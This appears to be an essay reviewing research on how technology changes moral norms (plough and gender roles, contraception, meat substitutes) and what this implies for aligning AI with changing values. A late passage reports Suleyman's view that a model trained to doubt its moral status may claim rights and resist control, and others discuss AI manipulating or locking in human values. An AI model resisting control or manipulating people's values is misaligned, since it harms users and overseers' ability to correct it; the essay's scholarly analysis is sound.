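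The authors think that plant-based and laboratory-grown meat could help move people away from factory-farmed meat. They draw on Pleasants, who argues that moral criticism of slavery became effective once wage labour offered a plausible alternative. Vegetarian food has long been available, but many people like the taste and texture of meat too much to switch. A convincing substitute would let them give up factory-farmed meat without losing much that they enjoy. This is a reasonable hope, but so far people's practices have changed less than their opinions. The case is therefore at best an unfinished revolution by the authors' definition, which requires a radical change in practices.

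### The plough and gender roles

The fourth case has much stronger evidence than the others. Some farming societies traditionally worked the soil with hoes and digging sticks, a job that men and women shared fairly evenly. Others used ploughs, which require upper-body strength and are harder to combine with childcare. In the societies that used ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women in the home. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that this division of labour shaped ideas about women's proper role, and Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested her suggestion in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*.

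They found that the descendants of plough societies have less equal attitudes to gender today, and that fewer of their women have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The pattern holds between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district. It remains when the researchers control for national income, inheritance rules, family structure, religion and how intensively people farmed. The effect is fairly small, as one would expect given how many other things influence gender roles.

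A society that already had unequal norms might have been readier to adopt the plough. To rule this out, Alesina and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Their variable was how well the local land and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing. A society's views about women can't change its climate, so if people from plough-friendly regions have less equal norms, the plough is a likely reason. The results agreed with the estimates made without the instrument. The method would mislead if such land affected gender norms by some other route, for instance by favouring a certain kind of state.

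Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who grew up in the same country, mostly far from any plough, those whose ancestors came from plough-using societies still believed less in gender equality. This suggests that families pass the norms on.

Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, repeated and extended the study. The link across countries held up in several new tests. For example, traditional plough use predicted women's participation in the labour force but not men's, so the link does not simply reflect a general difference in employment. Vu also found that folk tales in plough societies portray men as more dominant, and that the plough's effect on women's employment shrinks considerably after accounting for this, which supports the idea that the plough works through lasting norms. The findings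 on immigrants' children were less secure, as they became statistically imprecise when Vu accounted for differences in how well cultures preserve their traditions. With further survey data, Vu found that the inherited effect is weaker among people whose ancestors lived in an unstable climate, where old customs were presumably a poorer guide.

Hopster and colleagues doubt that the plough caused a moral revolution. A revolution requires a recognisably different morality before and after, and nobody knows what gender norms the societies that adopted the plough had beforehand. They may have been fairly equal hunter-gatherers, or herders among whom men already dominated. Hopster and colleagues therefore describe a divergence between two kinds of society, which is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

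### Five roles of technology

The authors use the four cases to identify five roles that technology can play in moral change. It can change which actions are possible, as contraceptives did for people who wanted sex with little risk of pregnancy. It can also change how expensive, difficult or rewarding an action is, and the authors single out what they call moral payoffs. If people already think a practice is wrong but find it too expensive or inconvenient to give up, a cheaper or easier alternative lets them live by their convictions. This may happen quickly, especially if activists are ready to argue for the change. Expense and inconvenience can also affect the convictions themselves, since someone who sees no alternative to eating meat may never seriously ask whether it is wrong.

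Third, a technology can unsettle established norms. If the argument about duelling is right, a new weapon destroyed the point of duelling by letting new people take part. People may lose confidence in the old norms without settling on new ones, so such disruption does not always lead to a revolution.

A technology can help to create a moral niche, an environment in which particular moral norms tend to arise and last. In societies that used the plough, families produced more food when men ploughed and women did the housework, so norms in favour of this arrangement were likely to spread. Men's greater economic power then gave them more say in public decisions, and children copied the adults they thought most like themselves. Customs such as dowry, which plough societies tend to develop, made sons more desirable than daughters. Each of these made the norms harder to change, even after most people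 had left farming.

Finally, people can use technology to empower or repress. Sanger supported the pill to advance a moral cause, while the farming industry uses technology to control animals and conceal how they live. Activists cannot always foresee what will follow. Some authors think the sexual revolution eventually helped make homosexuality more acceptable, a much wider change than a campaign for birth control needed to aim for.

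The five roles overlap a good deal. The pistol alone made new actions possible, changed the risks of duelling and perhaps unsettled a norm. The roles also describe different stages of a process. New options and drawbacks affect a person's choices directly, while a niche forms over generations as many such choices add up. A researcher could therefore learn more by asking how one role led to another than by asking which of the five explains a given case.

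### What the cases can establish

The four cases were picked because technology already seemed important in them, so they cannot show how strong any of the five roles is. For that, researchers would also need cases in which a similar technology arrived and morality stayed the same. Duelling could provide some. According to Shoemaker, it continued in France, Germany and Italy into the twentieth century. If pistols had opened it to the middle class there too, the argument about Britain would need another factor to explain why the custom died out so much earlier. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect only in the plough study, because only that study has a proper comparison group, the societies that farmed with hoes. The authors call for empirical research on how strongly different technologies affect morality.

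### Later lists of mechanisms

In 2023 Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, building partly on these case studies, published a more systematic list of six mechanisms in three groups. Technology affects decisions by changing people's options and how easy those options are to choose. It affects relationships by creating new ones, changing what people expect of each other and shifting the balance of power. It affects perception by giving people new information and new ways of picturing the world. Ultrasound, for instance, lets expectant parents see the fetus as a separate being and possibly as a patient.

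The two mechanisms for decisions closely match the first two roles in the earlier paper, and the balance of power roughly corresponds to empowerment and repression. Danaher and Sætra improve on the earlier list by making perception a separate mechanism. Hopster and colleagues discuss how technology exposes or hides animal suffering, but do not make this one of their five roles. The later list also covers everyday expectations better. For example, once everyone has a smartphone, colleagues may expect email replies in the evening and resent not getting them.

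However, none of the six mechanisms explains why a norm should outlast the technology that encouraged it. Danaher and Sætra do allow for indirect effects. For example, contraception may have first made sex outside marriage acceptable and then, because it sometimes failed, made having children outside marriage more acceptable. But the idea of a moral niche better fits the plough, whose influence persists among people who have never used one. Danaher and Sætra also work from illustrative examples and do not claim that any mechanism matters more than the others, so their list is more complete but no better tested.

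*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts also play a part. The ventilator, for example, did not by itself determine how doctors ought to treat patients without brain activity, but this became clearer as people developed the concept of brain death. The reply's other example is "reproductive autonomy", a concept whose moral implications took shape together with new medical technology. It treats this as a second-order mediation, meaning that concepts channel the moral effects of the changes in decisions, relationships and perception that Danaher and Sætra describe. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr likewise argue that autonomous weapons and gene editing challenge the concepts of responsibility and health, which pushes people to rethink their norms.

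This usefully corrects the five roles, which concentrate on what people can do and the burdens of doing it. The pill let people separate sex from reproduction, but they still had to decide whether to regard that as a freedom, a medical matter or a sin. The concepts available to them probably influenced the decision, and may help explain why the same technology changes morality more in one society than in another.

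## If AI changes moral norms, which values should it be aligned with?

Klenk and his co-authors do not answer this question. AI alignment is not a topic of their survey of moral revolutions or of the study of pistols, contraception, meat and ploughs. In recent years Klenk has written about AI mainly as a means of manipulation. His publication list on PhilPeople includes a 2024 research agenda on generative AI, which he thinks makes it possible to manipulate people automatically and on a large scale. The list includes no paper from 2024 to 2026 on how AI changes values. His current ERC project also concerns manipulation, by digital platforms and automated decision systems, according to the University of Technology Nuremberg's *ERC Starting Grant ‚CareNow!‘*.

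Klenk's co-author Ibo van de Poel comes closer to addressing this question. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), he advises AI designers not to look only at current values.

### Have the values changed, or only people's convictions?

In their 2023 paper on constitutivism, Klenk and van de Poel distinguish value disagreement from value change. In a value disagreement, people's convictions about what is valuable conflict, sometimes across time, whereas in value change the value itself changes and people's convictions follow. Their example is the Junkers G.38, a 1930s airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. Experts at the time thought it excellent, but modern passengers would find it deafening and airlines would find it too small. Today's experts would not say their predecessors were mistaken about the G.38, however, and Klenk and van de Poel take this as a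 sign of value change.

The example is not entirely convincing. Perhaps the G.38 was only ever good compared with other planes of its day, and no value has changed. Klenk and van de Poel's other example, sustainability, is better, because it is now a standard for good airliners and was not one in the 1930s. Even here, someone could object that people always had reason to avoid damaging the climate and only later learned that aircraft damage it.

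The distinction matters for alignment, though Klenk and van de Poel do not draw this conclusion. Suppose developers train a medical assistant to guard patients' data strictly, and fifteen years later most people want it to share the data for research. If only people's convictions about privacy have changed, one generation may be wrong, and the developers have to ask which. If the value of privacy itself has changed, the assistant was right at first and now needs updating, although nobody made a mistake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that alignment researchers rarely define values, which leaves them poorly prepared to tell these cases apart.

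Klenk and van de Poel ask whether constitutivism can explain both phenomena. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of this theory, certain kinds of things have standards of goodness that follow from what they are and do not depend on what people happen to want. Anyone who knows what an umbrella is also knows what makes a good one, which is not true of a pebble.

Genuine disagreement and value change are then hard to explain. Two people who both know what a civil aircraft is must know its standards, so they cannot disagree about them. If one praises the G.38 and the other criticises it, they must be judging it as different kinds of thing or comparing it with different planes, so they do not really disagree. And if the standards come from what a civil aircraft is, dwindling oil supplies or new public concerns cannot change them. A new standard such as sustainability would have to belong to a new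 kind of thing, so people would have replaced one value with another, rather than a single value changing continuously.

A constitutivist could reply that the kind "civil aircraft" fixes only the relevant virtues, such as range, comfort and low fuel consumption, while a narrower kind, "aircraft from the 1930s", sets how much of each is enough. On this view, the G.38 met the thresholds of its time, so its admirers were right. Klenk and van de Poel reject this reply because the narrower kind would help determine what is good. If it counts as a kind that fixes standards, its standards cannot change either. If it doesn't, Thomson has to give up her distinction between kinds that fix standards and kinds that don't.

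They aim this argument at Thomson's version and leave open whether other constitutivists can escape it. They don't offer their own theory of how values change. Still, developers who hoped to work out how an AI assistant should behave from the idea of a good assistant alone would face a similar difficulty.

### The moral status of AI

The treatment of AI systems better illustrates what alignment involves while norms are in dispute, because people still disagree about it, whereas everyone now agrees that the G.38 is obsolete. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. An adult human is both, and a dog is only a patient.

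*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023), a chapter to which Klenk contributed, uses robots to illustrate three kinds of conceptual disruption. In a conceptual gap, people lack a suitable concept. For example, there may be reason to give intelligent machines some moral status, but neither reflective humans nor sentient animals are a good model for it. In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept seems to apply, as when a social robot seems both alive and lifeless. In a conceptual misalignment, a concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values people hold on reflection. Joanna Bryson, for instance, fears that treating robots as moral patients would make societies harder to govern.

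Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp, who had both worked on the chapter, criticised this scheme in 2024. The chapter defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept. But in a gap no existing concept applies, so there may be no concept whose meaning is challenged. They also find "overlap" misleading because most overlaps are harmless, as when "brown" and "dog" both apply to a brown dog. Overlaps cause trouble only if the concepts are incompatible, so they speak of "conflicts" instead. They define a disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme.

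This fits AI well, because doubts about whether a machine can be a moral agent soon lead to doubts about who is responsible for what it does. But Marchiori and Scharp leave misalignments for later work, and much of the dispute about AI's moral status is about them. People can agree that the concept of a moral patient could cover machines but disagree about whether it should.

In October 2026, while this dispute continued, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the rule covers only extreme cases of repeated, purposeless cruelty. Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research remain allowed. Anthropic enforces the ban through a feature from August 2025 that lets Claude end a conversation. It described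 that feature as part of its work on "potential model welfare", but the new policy does not explicitly cite model welfare (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI*, 2026). Someone could therefore support the ban without thinking that Claude can suffer, for example because they think practising cruelty is bad for the user.

A few weeks earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had attacked the idea of model welfare in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), writing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He objects above all to Claude's constitution, a training document in which Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient. He thinks a model trained this way will act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and that people may be unable to control it. He repeated the objection in a podcast interview, which TechSpot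 reported in December in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said Microsoft would not take comparable measures.

Suleyman could be right about control and wrong about consciousness, or the other way round. Researchers could test his prediction about control by training otherwise identical models with and without the disputed passages. They have no comparable test for consciousness, and a model's statements about itself are poor evidence. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 15 to 20% probability that it is conscious, but that answer may just reflect its training.

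Society has no single view of an AI's moral status, so developers cannot resolve the matter by giving the AI society's view. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three alignment methods: crowdsourcing moral opinions, training a model on human feedback about its answers, and training it on a written constitution. They argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy.

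### How an aligned AI could serve the wrong values

Agreement would not be enough either, because people may agree on mistaken values. An AI aligned with majority opinion in a slave-owning society would have helped to run slavery. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider a more general reason for doubt, which is that evolution may have shaped people's moral beliefs without regard to whether they are true. They favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment in which, roughly, several moral views share influence over the system. This limits the damage if one view is wrong, but it would help less with an error that all of them share.

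Even values that are right at first can become outdated. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises alignment research on moral questions for neglecting changes in people's preferences over time. The study found that these preferences changed through different mechanisms in different participants, and that the mechanisms call for different approaches to alignment. For example, someone who gives a new answer about which patient should get scarce treatment may have reconsidered, or may just be tired. An AI should adopt the new answer only if the person has reconsidered, but this will be difficult to determine because irrelevant features of a situation easily influence moral judgement. *ProgressGym* (2024) uses a millennium of moral progress to guide alignment, but researchers must first judge which historical changes were progress.

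Finally, an AI may change the values it should serve. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. She concludes that developers must prevent AI from causing illegitimate changes or blocking legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem.

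AI could also block moral change, a less obvious danger than manipulation. Ammann gives the example of school grades. Once a school measures achievement by grades, pupils and teachers may lose sight of wisdom and curiosity, which grades capture badly. Similarly, an AI that pursued an explicit list of values could make people less able to notice what the list leaves out. The worst case is value lock-in, in which people can no longer revise the values a system has entrenched. The plough's lasting influence on gender norms may be a mild precedent.

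*The message hidden within the pattern* (2026) calls a related danger the "reverse alignment problem". People gradually become more machine-like, so they fit the machines better even though the machines have not improved. A test that compared an AI system's behaviour with people's current preferences would not detect this, and the system would score higher the more it had adapted people to itself.

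This also means a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Frequent retraining on people's latest preferences would keep a system up to date. But if those preferences partly result from using the system, retraining would reinforce its influence and carry any mistakes people currently make into the next version.

### Which changes should an AI follow?

Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about, so an AI that keeps up with changing values need not accept every value people end up with, such as those they acquired through propaganda. In one of her examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up loving jazz, but only Daniel directed the process and could have stopped or changed course at any time. A third person, Finley,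 learns to love jazz from videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps offering. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but such platforms can exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

Klenk's work on manipulation suggests a more definite verdict on Finley, although he has not applied it to Ammann's problem. He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they do not choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the person they influence. A platform that selects videos only to keep people watching meets this description, even if the videos happen to contain good reasons for liking jazz. So a developer might disregard changes in values that a system brought about in this way. This criterion may exclude too much, since much of ordinary life, including fashion and most advertising, also influences people without much regard for reasons. It may also miss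 some inauthentic changes in values, which *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) treats as a matter of more than manipulation.

Ammann accepts that her criterion would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, since people would have had no control over the change. She thinks that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes, which seems right for a technology that a few companies control.

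But her criterion does not rule out moral decline, because people could deliberate freely and still adopt cruel norms. To recognise this as decline, one needs a standard for comparing the old morality with the new. Lane, like Baker, thinks that the two sides of a moral revolution apply different standards. According to the PhilPeople abstract of *Deep disagreement across moral revolutions* (2024), Lane argues that this challenges the possibility of moral progress. If so, an AI could not tell whether morality had declined by consulting either side.

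How much people can know about future moral changes also matters. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) distinguish eight ways people today could respond to the likelihood that morality will change radically again. They do not defend any of the eight, but they show that the choice depends heavily on how certain one is about the future. Someone who is confident that later generations will condemn factory farming, and for good reasons, may have a reason to oppose it now. Expecting only that some present norm will look terrible is a reason for humility and for keeping options open, but not for changing any particular norm.

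Developers are mostly in the second position. The most defensible policy is therefore probably to align AI provisionally with people's considered present values. People would decide when to update the system, through a process they can follow and reverse, and prohibitions on the gravest harms would be the hardest to change. This policy is an inference from the work described here, and none of these authors proposes it in this form. It would also delay some valuable reforms. For example, an equally cautious AI in 1800 might have slowed the acceptance of women's rights.

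### Learning from moral experiments

A provisional policy is only useful if people can find out that their values need revising. Klenk and van de Poel (2021), in *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments*, propose a way to learn even when the moral standards themselves are uncertain. They think that reliable moral judgement usually requires relevant experience, as when people become vegetarians after seeing an animal slaughtered. Politicians who had to weigh lives against livelihoods in 2020 had never ordered a lockdown of a whole population, and more deliberation could not have given them that experience.

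A moral experiment is meant to supply it, and has four features:

1. It is collective, unlike the individual "experiments in living" that John Stuart Mill recommended.
2. It is structured, so that two or more otherwise similar groups have different direct experiences of the same moral problem.
3. It has a goal, which is to understand that problem better.
4. An institution gathers, discusses and interprets the results.

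Different countries' responses to COVID-19 were a little like such an experiment. Italy locked down strictly, while the United States had looser rules, which led to more deaths, and people's considered judgements of each approach could inform later decisions. But the countries were hard to compare. In December 2020 Sweden, which relied more on individual responsibility, had a lower death rate than Italy, Spain or the United States but a much higher one than Norway or Denmark. Geography, population and culture may explain some of these differences. Klenk and van de Poel suggest that a country could instead try different measures in different regions.

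They do not discuss consent or irreversible harm, which seem to be the more serious difficulties. Patients can refuse to join a medical trial, but people cannot easily opt out of the rules where they live. Governments do impose untested policies on everyone without individual consent, so a regional experiment may be no worse if officials do not know which policy is better. Assigning a region to a policy they believed inferior would be much harder to defend. Irreversible harm is objectionable in itself and also distorts the results. People who died under a lax policy cannot help judge it, so the survivors' verdict will probably be too favourable.

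The method could still help with AI, particularly with systems that change the values they are meant to serve, because only a comparison group can show how much of the change the systems caused. For example, some school districts could give pupils a chatbot that describes itself as a mere tool, similar districts could give them one that leaves its moral status open, and others could use neither. An independent panel could later compare how the pupils treated machines and one another. The groups would not stay entirely separate, since pupils would use other AI systems at home. Pupils might also approve of a chatbot because they had grown fond of it, so the panel would need to hear from all the groups. Ending the experiment might not undo the pupils' new attitudes, which is a good reason to begin with few pupils and for a short time.
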